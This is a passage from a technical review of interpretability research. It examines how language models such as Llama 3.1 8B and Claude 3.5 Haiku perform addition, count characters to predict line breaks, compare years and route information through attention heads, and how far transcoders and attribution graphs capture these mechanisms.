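Some CLT features aren't periodic. Ameisen and colleagues found important ones for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. A feature for numbers that start with 95 covers 95 and everything from 950 to 959, and no small set of regular waves produces that pattern. Such features may be part of what the helix leaves out. They fit more easily with a bag of heuristics, which can include almost any useful pattern.

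One feature is hard to place in either description. It promotes what Ameisen and colleagues call "simple numbers", which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. It looks more like a general bias toward certain numbers than a step in calculating a sum.

The mismatch could also come from the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues say their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Some of the less important features are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, and they suspect these may be artifacts of how the model stores numbers. A sparse dictionary that divides a circular representation of numbers into segments would produce features of this kind even if the model had no separate unit for each one.

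### The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

To settle the matter, researchers need a model in which they know which parts of the MLP do the addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons.

They first looked for the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. They trained a small set of directions $R$ until copying only the components along $R$ from one prompt to another changed the answer to match the copied sum. They then measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies within that set:

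$$\omega(d) = \frac{\|R^{\top} d\|}{\|d\|}$$

The 28 neurons are those with $\omega$ above 0.4. With 16 directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have an $\omega$ of about 0.06.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping those 28 and removing all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%. Most of the remaining loss came from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods.

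The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with its group's period, and the neuron writes to the dial with the same period. Together, the neurons in a group make the dial point to the correct remainder. Two neurons handle odd and even sums. Without them, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers, such as 13 or 15 when the answer is 14.

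The model also uses the same neurons for problems that contain no plus sign. To find the month six months after August, it appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state into its processing of an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. A feature for a particular sum could therefore also be active in a question about dates, so a label based only on sums would be too narrow.

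Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, the gate and the up projection. In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use the gate for one number and the up projection for the other. In one neuron, the gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the up projection responds when the hours to add leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product detects that pair of remainders, so the neuron resembles an entry in a small lookup table. The heuristic and dial accounts may therefore describe the same neurons, since a neuron can detect a simple pattern and still help turn a dial. On plain sums, however, the gate and the up projection each depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

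### Transcoder features for the same neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski used this layer to test how a transcoder represents a mechanism that researchers already understand. They examined three transcoders with 32,768 to 262,144 features and selected features by the same rule, $\omega > 0.4$. This gave 48 to 87 features, with the same set of periods as the neurons.

Most of the selected features were neuron features. In the transcoder with 87 selected features, 63 had a decoder closely aligned with one of the 28 neurons (cosine above 0.7). Their operand plots also resembled those of the matching neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. In this layer, then, the transcoder mostly copied the model's neurons instead of building a table of digit pairs.

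A feature with one threshold can partly imitate a gated neuron by reading the sum of the gate and up directions. If each reading is 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are 1, and a feature with a threshold of 1.5 on the sum also outputs 1 only in that case. But if the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is 0, the product is 0 while the sum is above the threshold. Such cases could be one reason the match is imperfect.

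The researchers then subtracted the contributions of different groups from the output of the original MLP and measured the accuracy on sums.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 transcoder features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 well-aligned features | 75.2% |
| The 63 well-aligned features, subtracted twice | 43.7% |
| Only the 24 weaker features | No noticeable change |

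Removing the 87 features does almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the features account for most of this layer's contribution to the sum. This doesn't show that the transcoder could replace the layer, because the test only removes what the features write. It doesn't run the model on addition with the transcoder's output in place of the layer's.

### Are the weaker features artifacts?

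Shabalin and Piotrowski think the 24 weaker features are artifacts of incomplete training. These features' encoders have little in common with those of the neurons, and only ten of the features are active on sums. Those ten have some periodic structure, but no single neuron has the same pattern, and predicting their activations requires combining all 28 neurons. Removing only the 24 weaker features had no noticeable effect, even when the researchers subtracted up to four times their contribution.

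The table weakens this conclusion. Removing the 63 well-aligned features leaves an accuracy of 75.2%, but also removing the weaker ones lowers it to 30.6%. If both figures are for a single subtraction, as the text implies, the weaker features account for about 45 more points, and at most ten of them can be responsible.

Accuracy can survive the removal of either of two groups of features but fall when both are removed. Suppose the right answer leads the next-best one by 5 logits. The well-aligned features contribute 4 and the weaker ones 2, while everything else favours the wrong answer by 1. The model still answers correctly without the well-aligned features, with a lead of 1, or without the weaker ones, with a lead of 3. Without both, the lead becomes −1 and the answer changes. An accuracy test that removes only the weaker features would therefore miss their contribution.

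The weakly aligned features could still be artifacts in another sense. A transcoder divides the MLP's output among its features, and a poorly trained one may represent part of that output with features that mix several neurons. Such features would carry real information about the sum without corresponding to any unit of the model. One could test this by retraining the transcoder from a different initialization and checking whether only the well-aligned features return.

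The result also comes from one layer of one model. Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so it is unclear whether its lookup features match individual neurons in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues also used a different kind of replacement layer, a CLT, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used transcoders for a single layer.

### Carries and longer numbers

Two-digit sums are a convenient test because models such as Llama 3.1 8B read and write numbers up to 999 as single tokens. Neither the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the dials need a separate carrying step. The rough estimate only has to be within about five of the correct sum.

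This shortcut gets harder as numbers grow. For a sum near 50,000, an estimate within five of the right answer has to be accurate to one part in 10,000. A model that splits numbers into groups of three digits also has to write the first group before the second. In 123,456 + 789,987, the first groups add up to 912, but the answer is 913,443 because 456 and 987 make 1,443. The model has to account for that carry when it writes 913, before it has written 443.

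Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch to add such multi-token numbers. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned circular number representations. When every number was a single token, the models could solve the task in several ways, and whether they learned circular representations depended on the optimiser. This suggests that adding multi-token numbers makes models more likely to learn circular representations, but the study did not use replacement layers.

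None of the studies discussed here tests whether a sparse replacement layer preserves carries. A direct test would run a replacement model on sums of matched size without a carry (such as 36 + 53) and with one (such as 36 + 59). It would then use sums such as 4,999 + 1, where one carry triggers the next. If transcoders lose carries, accuracy should fall as the chain of carries gets longer, even when FVU on ordinary text is low.

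### Multiplication

There is even less evidence on multiplication, and none of it comes from a case study that traces a product through a replacement model. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results for GPT-J give some reason to expect that multiplication uses a different mechanism from addition. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix recovered about 66% of the effect of the complete vector and PCA recovered 85%. For addition, the helix recovered 86% and PCA 74%. They conclude that number vectors may have further structure that the model uses for other tasks.

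A lookup table could still supply the last digit of a product, because two numbers ending in 6 and 9 always have a product ending in 4. The other digits are harder. The product of 36 and 59 is 2,124, so narrowing it down to a range of ten numbers takes an estimate accurate to about a quarter of a percent. The tens digit depends on 3 × 9 and 6 × 5 as well as the carry from 6 × 9. A sparse layer would need more tables and more steps than for addition, or a feature for each product that the model has memorised. Memorised products are plausible for small multiplication tables, which are common in text, but less so for two-digit numbers.

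### Arithmetic in written reasoning

Models often break a long calculation into short steps by writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues asked whether attribution graphs can reveal which steps are wrong.

They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and drew a graph for each step. From each graph they computed statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to tell correct from incorrect steps. On artificial arithmetic problems it had an AUC of 92.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The best of the other methods, which used either the output probabilities or the model's internal vectors, had 76.5%. (Most of those methods involved no training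 on the task, but two trained classifiers that read the internal vectors reached only about 54%.)

The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (70.2% against 62.6%). The signs of an error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on the artificial arithmetic problems scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best method without graphs.

Even on arithmetic, the classifier isn't accurate enough to be a practical checker. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones. If one step in 100 were wrong, it would raise about 39 false alarms for every error it caught. Producing the graphs also takes a lot of compute, so Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific tool.

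The result shows that the graphs differ when a step goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that the transcoders capture the calculation itself. The classifier uses the shape of a graph and the strength of its features, not what the features represent. A transcoder might reconstruct the digits badly and still show more scattered activity on difficult steps, which would be enough for the classifier to detect errors.

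The researchers also used a graph to correct an error. Given (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, multiplied that by 7 to get 98, and then added 7 to get 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph contained a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

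In the first example, the model chose the wrong operation, but every calculation it wrote was correct, including 7 × 14 = 98. The intervention therefore shows that a transcoder feature can influence which operation comes next, but not that the transcoders reproduce how the model multiplies. To show that, researchers would need steps in which the model chooses the right operation but gets a digit wrong, and a graph showing where the digit changed.

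## Counting, position and number comparison

Unlike addition problems, which state both numbers in the prompt, some tasks require the model to count a quantity that the text never states. The most detailed study of such a task, by Gurnee and colleagues, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text. An older task, in which GPT-2 must name a year later than the one in the prompt, shows how sparse layers handle a comparison when the text does state the number.

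### Predicting the end of a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often keep their lines within a fixed width. A model trained on such text learns to predict a newline when the next word won't fit. It has to do this from tokens alone, which don't explicitly include their length in characters.

Suppose the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", and the line would fit at 46 characters.

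Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the current character count and for the width of the previous line activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the planned word "aluminum" to activate features that predict a newline.

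The features come from a crosscoder, an SAE variant with one dictionary for several layers of the residual stream. The study therefore shows how sparse features describe a count, but it doesn't test replacing an MLP with a transcoder.

### The count as a curve

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This at first suggests that the model stores the count in the simplest way, along one direction, with larger counts further out.

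But Gurnee and colleagues found that the average vectors for the 150 counts form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and that six directions account for 95% of the variation among them. The ten overlapping features cover this curve. On the word "called" in the example, two of them are active, one with a range of about 35 to 55 characters and the other about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases. Using only these ten features, the researchers could rebuild the average vector for each of the 150 counts quite closely, though the rebuilt curve has slight kinks near the features' own directions.

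The count is imprecise. Classifiers that read it after layer 1 had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, although a difference of one character can determine whether "aluminum" fits. Later layers make the estimate more precise.

Two interventions on the original model show that it uses the curve. When the researchers erased the main count directions from one early layer, the prediction loss rose a lot only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the apparent count on the aluminum prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average vector for a count of $c$, they replaced the vector $a$ with

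$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

They made this change in three early layers, on the last two tokens. Making it only within the six-dimensional space was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token has features for the width of the line it ends. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. These heads attend from the current token to the previous newline when the count is slightly below the width.

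Attention could not make this comparison if the count and the width were each represented as a single number along a straight line. The attention score multiplies the two, so it would grow with both. A count of 45 would score 2,250 against a width of 50 and 4,500 against a width of 100, even though only the first line is nearly full.

On a circle, a head can rotate one quantity to line up with the other. As a simplified example, suppose the model stores the count $i$ and the width $k$ on two circles, one that turns 2 degrees per character and one that turns 10. If the head rotates the count forward by 5 characters on both, the score is

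$$\cos\big(2^\circ (k-i-5)\big) + \cos\big(10^\circ (k-i-5)\big)$$

With 5 characters remaining, both terms are 1 and the score is 2. With 20 remaining, the slow circle alone would still give 0.87, but the fast one gives −0.87, so the total is zero. The extra dimensions therefore make the comparison sharper. They also produce a smaller peak of 1.33 at 40 characters remaining, where the fast circle has almost made a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found weaker secondary peaks like this in Claude and call them ringing. They think the softmax in attention keeps these peaks from causing problems.

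To measure the alignment between count and width in the model, researchers trained one set of classifiers for the count and another for the width. In the residual stream, the two sets' directions had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's QK circuit transformed them, the best-matched pairs had similarities of nearly 1, and in these pairs the width was slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

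A single boundary head isn't enough to track how many characters remain, since one such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 remaining. The outputs of two other heads, with different offsets, vary most between 10 and 20 characters and between 5 and 15, respectively. The sum of the heads' outputs covers the whole range evenly, and two dimensions account for 92% of its variation. Intervening on those two dimensions changed the newline prediction.

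The model makes the last comparison, between the characters remaining and the length of the next word, on a single token. It stores the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions with little curvature, so one flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether a newline should follow. Some of the error comes from cases where the model expected a different word.

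This step is easier for a sparse layer than the expected order of difficulty suggested. Estimating a difference needs a feature for each pair of ranges, but a yes-or-no comparison needs only one threshold. Subtracting the characters remaining from the length of the next word gives 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum" and 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin", so a feature with a threshold of zero gives the right answer for both. The graph for the aluminum prompt has a feature much like this, which is active only when the next word would exceed the limit and influences the output more than any other feature.

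### Ten features or one curve?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two true descriptions of the same thing, each with a drawback. A count can be described in terms of which features are active and how strongly, or as a position on a curve. In the curve description, a boundary head twists the curve to line it up with another.

The features break the computation into many small pieces, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". If ten features cover the count and another ten cover the width, a full account of one boundary head lists up to 100 interactions, whereas the geometric account needs only one twist and its offset. A reader of the list alone may not notice that the interactions all follow the same rule.

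The curve is simpler to read but harder to find, because one has to know in advance which quantity to look for, and that quantity must be measurable and ordered. A character count meets these requirements much better than the meaning of a planned word, for which the researchers relied on features alone. Their first attempt, without features, went poorly because they trained probes for the wrong quantities and didn't expect the line width to appear only on newline tokens.

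The features were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text of known width. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the study on open models, reports the same difficulty. Its SAE features had hill-shaped responses to position, but automatically generated labels often missed their role in counting.

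Finding such curves automatically would help. On artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues could recover them even when features had tiled them. They first had to work out which features belong together from the activations alone, which is ambiguous. Two features may be active together because they cover neighbouring parts of one curve, or because two separate topics often occur in the same text.

The ten count features seem to be a stable description. Dictionaries of three sizes gave very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the ever finer tiling Michaud and colleagues worried about doesn't happen here. They did see some splitting by line width. Three features cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at all widths, another mainly on long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

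### Position features in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for position features in Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters, then plotted a tuning curve for each feature and each neuron, showing its average activity at every position in the line.

At layer 20, seven of the eight cleanest position features followed the tuning curve of a single neuron, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.98. Most of the seven were also neuron features by the usual test of encoder and decoder directions. One had a tuning curve similar to its neuron's but different weights.

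The weights matter because similar tuning curves are common. The eighth feature has no matching neuron by weight, yet 462 neurons have tuning curves that correlate with its tuning curve at more than 0.7. Without support from the weights, a tuning-curve correlation of 0.44 would be weak evidence of a match.

This result bears on whether tiling comes from the transcoder's sparsity penalty or from the model. If the MLP's own neurons already respond to limited ranges of position, the transcoder has mostly copied an existing division. The comparison may slightly exaggerate how narrow the neurons' ranges are, because Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron's activity only when it was among the 32 strongest in the layer.

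Eight hand-picked features are also a small sample. A looser filter, which accepted any feature with a single bump in its tuning curve, yielded 142 features across all 34 layers, and only 27 of them (19%) were neuron features. These began to appear at layer 18, where the count first forms a clear spiral in the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve already appears in the first few layers.

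The transcoder describes position clearly at layer 20, but Gemma may depend more on an earlier form of the count that produces no clean features. The count directions had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the curve looks more like a line compressed at one end. Removing neurons in the later layers reduced the accuracy of newline predictions only slightly.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

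Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with two digits above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien explained much of this in 2023 by studying individual neurons. They found that the layer 10 MLP was important, and that some of its neurons raise the logits of years after 1737 and lower those of earlier years.

Dunefsky and colleagues reused the task in 2024 as an early test of transcoders. They ran the prompt with all 100 values for the last two digits of the year. The layer 10 features that varied most across these prompts each respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of later years. They receive their input from features for two-digit numbers, through one attention head in layer 9.

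They then either replaced the MLP with the transcoder and kept only its $k$ most variable features, or kept the MLP with only its $k$ most variable neurons. They scored each version by how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. This tests the replacement layer itself on a specific task, which the case studies of Llama's addition neurons did not do.

With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features performed better than MLP neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop. That feature raises the logits of all years about equally, so it doesn't help with the comparison. Even the whole transcoder didn't match the original MLP, possibly because features that respond to ranges of years allow only an approximate comparison. For example, a feature that responds to every year from 30 to 40 and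 promotes the years after 40 doesn't promote 1738 when the prompt has 1737.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder for the same model, with about 590,000 features and an L0 of 79. The researchers drew an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the year in the prompt and measured how each feature affected the logit of every possible answer.

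Many of the features had something to do with large or later numbers, but few made the comparison that the neurons make:

| Feature | Years in the prompt that matter | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature for the answer "18" | Almost no dependence on the year | Promotes years above about 12, and most strongly those above 60 |
| Narrow greater-than feature | 06 to 14 | Promotes years from about 10 to 30 |
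| Narrowest feature | Only 11 | Promotes years around 11 |
| Inverse feature | Below 27 | Promotes low years and suppresses high ones |
| Parity feature | Odd years | Promotes even years |

The strongest feature would promote 62 even after 1790. That works well after 1711, because nearly all two-digit numbers are above 11, so a general preference for large numbers is almost as good as a comparison. A single prompt with such a low year can't separate the two. The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table, and a prompt with 1780 would probably need different ones. (The parity feature also responds in phrases such as "pros and cons", just before the second of two opposites.)

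Goodfire considers the result a partial success. The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments behind the neuron account, but its results were less clean. The method may be partly responsible, because choosing features on many prompts might have removed those that matter only for 1711. The measurement also takes each feature in isolation, and for several features its results didn't match the texts that activate them most. For instance, the strongest feature tends to be active before the latest year in a passage, which suggests that it is more sensitive to context than its effect on the logits implies.

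Neither study explains why the model attends to the first year. Dunefsky and colleagues treat attention patterns as fixed, and Goodfire analysed only features at the last token.

### Adding up the characters in a line

In the greater-than task, attention only has to copy the year from one token, whereas it has to build a line's character count from the lengths of many tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to do this. Suppose the head gives a weight of $\alpha$ to each token since the last newline and the rest of its attention to the newline itself. If it writes nothing for the newline and an amount proportional to the length $\ell_j$ for each other token, its output after $n$ tokens is

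$$\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a 42-character line gives 2.1. The method fails after 20 tokens, when no attention is left for the newline, but other heads could then take over.

The real heads are less exact. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, it writes a count of about 40, lower if the tokens it attends to are short and higher if they are long. Other heads switch at different distances. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs forms a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

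Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of their analysis. Even a perfect transcoder would therefore reproduce only a small part of how the model computes the count.

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows some of how the model computes the count, because it can trace a count feature back to features for the lengths of earlier tokens. But much of the information is in the attention pattern, which the graph doesn't explain. For example, if a head still attends to the newline, the current token is near the start of the line, but the graph treats that attention weight as a constant. A sparse MLP replacement can thus capture how the model uses a count already represented at a token, and how it determines whether a word fits, but not how the count got there. Lorsa might do better, since its heads also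 write along single directions, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test it.

The researchers did show that predicting a line break depends heavily on where the counting heads attend. Some of these heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in code diffs. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads divided their attention between the newline and "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly from code, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the newline.

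## Deciding where to attend: induction, multiple choice and long-range retrieval

Predicting a line break depends on where a few heads attend, but MLP features still perform an identifiable part of the computation, such as checking whether the next word fits. In other tasks, nearly all of the computation goes into finding the right token, and copying from it is simple. Attribution graphs that replace only the MLPs explain least about these tasks, because they take the attention patterns as given.

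Three prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku show the problem. In one, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" straight to features that promote "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not that it chose "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph might have a weaker edge from "Bob" with nothing to show why it was weaker.

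When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). The graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but it doesn't show why the smallness features activate the largeness features here and not in a sentence about a small house.

The last prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from features on the letter "B" and from a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identifies 1945 as the correct year, which is the only hard step.

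A good graph score doesn't rule out this gap. In *CLT-Forge*, for example, a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77.

### From an attention score to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with a method they call QK attribution. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the current token (the query side) and one from the token it might attend to (the key side). An SAE on the residual stream describes each vector as a sum of active features, a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

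$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are activations on the two tokens. Multiplying out the score gives

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j \,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features. The researchers rank all the terms by size, including those with a bias or an error, and examine the largest first.

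Suppose two features are active on the second "Aunt" and two on "Sally". With invented numbers, the four pairs might contribute as follows:

| Feature on "Aunt" | Feature on "Sally" | Activations | Weight through $W_{QK}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Aunt" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 3 and 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| A name comes next | First name | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A name comes next | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
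| The word "Aunt" | First name | 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs add up to 8.4. If the bias terms add 1.0 and the error terms 0.6, the score is 10. A reader would conclude that the head attends to "Sally" mainly because it is an aunt's name, and partly because it is a name.

Reconstruction error affects an attention score more than it affects an ordinary edge, because it enters through both the query and the key. If features supply 90% of what the head reads from each token, pairs of features account for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score.

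### Which heads carried the edge

A model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute a head loading, the part of an edge that passes through one head. For a source feature $s$ on an earlier token and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, \alpha^{h}_{t,s}$$

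where $\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$ is the attention weight between the two tokens. The loading depends on what the head writes as well as where it attends. If one head attends with a weight of 0.9 but turns the source into the target with a strength of only 0.1, the product is 0.09. A head with a weight of 0.3 and a strength of 1 gets 0.3, so it matters more than three times as much to this edge.

This works only if the two features are one layer apart, because over longer distances the influence can pass through far too many chains of heads, even in a graph built with a CLT. The SAEs after every layer break these chains into single-layer steps, so there is only one loading per head to compute.

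To explain an edge, one picks the heads with the largest loadings and reads the list of feature pairs for each of them.

### Two steps of induction

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a few attention heads carry the name to the end of the text. Their feature pairs suggest that they combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this in the original model. They weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on the "Sally" token, but only where the chosen heads compute their attention, so the heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is stronger evidence than removing the name itself would give, because removing it would also disrupt the copying.

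The researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of all heads to get the effect, which would be 4 to 14 heads in a 144-head model like GPT-2 Small. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers that had ignored the name begin to attend to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. An attribution graph can't predict this compensation because it contains only the attention that occurred on the original prompt.

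The search can succeed only if "Sally" is already marked as an aunt's name. Other heads mark it at the first "Sally", where a feature for first names matches a feature for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the previous token. The heads then copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt".

One head can use several independent matches. When a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" breaks off at "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". The head matches a "Mary" feature on the current token with a feature for the token after "Mary". It also matches features for the names of aunts and uncles with each other. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak, so the "Mary" feature doesn't match aunts' names in general.

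This is why comparing tokens along a single direction is too crude. If that direction combined "Mary" with "aunt's name" on both the query and key sides, the score would be a product such as $(m+n)(m'+n')$, which contains the unwanted cross terms $mn'$ and $nm'$. The match therefore needs at least two dimensions. This fits the finding in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that Lorsa got much worse when its QK circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads.

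Induction can also match things other than words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing attention heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps with line breaks in rhyming verse. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the newline after "dream". The main query-side feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represents a newline after an "ee" sound. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

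The head finds a newline and promotes a newline, which is the same output as in literal copying. The rhyme and plain repetition differ only in the QK circuit, so with attention frozen, their graphs could contain the same edge from "newline" to "predict a newline".

### Opposites

*Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* had already identified heads that turn a word into its opposite, in models of various sizes and designs. It found them from their OV matrices, which map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". An OV matrix doesn't explain why a head does this only when the context requires an opposite.

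On the French prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries the edges from small to large. Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side of these heads' attention made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak) instead. Weakening the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The request for an opposite thus works largely by directing attention to the adjective.

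*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model with sparse attention uses a similar circuit to produce the opposite of "large". A few heads move information from "large" to the end of the prompt and transform it linearly into "small". Some query features respond to words for opposition or contrast, and others to large quantities.

### How the model picks option B

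Before QK attribution, Ameisen and colleagues had found three features active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess how.

Kamath and colleagues found that the feature pairs confirm the main part of the guess. Where the model is about to answer, a feature for answering a multiple-choice question pairs with the "correct answer" feature on the option's text. The query-side bias also interacts with "correct answer", so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a question, and more strongly with one. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and they report that the results support the mechanism.

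This explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but not how it marks 1945 as correct. In the graph, the mark appears to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide how the model combines these features across tokens. Fixing the gap in attention therefore exposed the reconstruction error of the sparse features, which affects the same prompt at a different point.

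The label "answer selection" also proved too narrow. When Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which one of these heads is most active, none of the top examples they saw was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to copy any content that the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, such as the right label for a review's sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think these may all be one general behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples.

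Even a simple head can follow a rule that the feature pairs don't reveal. One head attends from the end of a year to its start, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, and its feature pairs are sensible on each example. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attribution explains one attention score at a time, so researchers have to test separately whether the explanation holds for other inputs.

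### Checking a statement without working out the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does this by recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the one in the question.

Whether or not the colour fits, features on "banana" contribute to the features that determine the answer, and the differences between these inputs don't explain why one prompt leads to "Yes" and the other to "No". The prompts differ in which heads carry the information. When the colour fits, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" and writes a signal that the property is plausible. When it doesn't fit, another group attends to the same token and writes a signal that the statement is discordant. A graph that adds up all heads in one edge doesn't show which group carried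 the information.

The researchers tested the circuit on the yellow banana by changing only the query input of these heads, where they weakened one "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No".

The same heads seem to check sums. For the question "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5". A feature for numbers that increase in steps of 5 matches the "5" and would count against a "6" in its place. Again, there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum first. A transcoder could therefore reproduce every lookup feature for addition and still miss how the model checks a stated sum.

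### What a list of pairs leaves out

Softmax makes each attention weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so how much a head attends to a token depends only on the differences between that token's score and the other tokens' scores.

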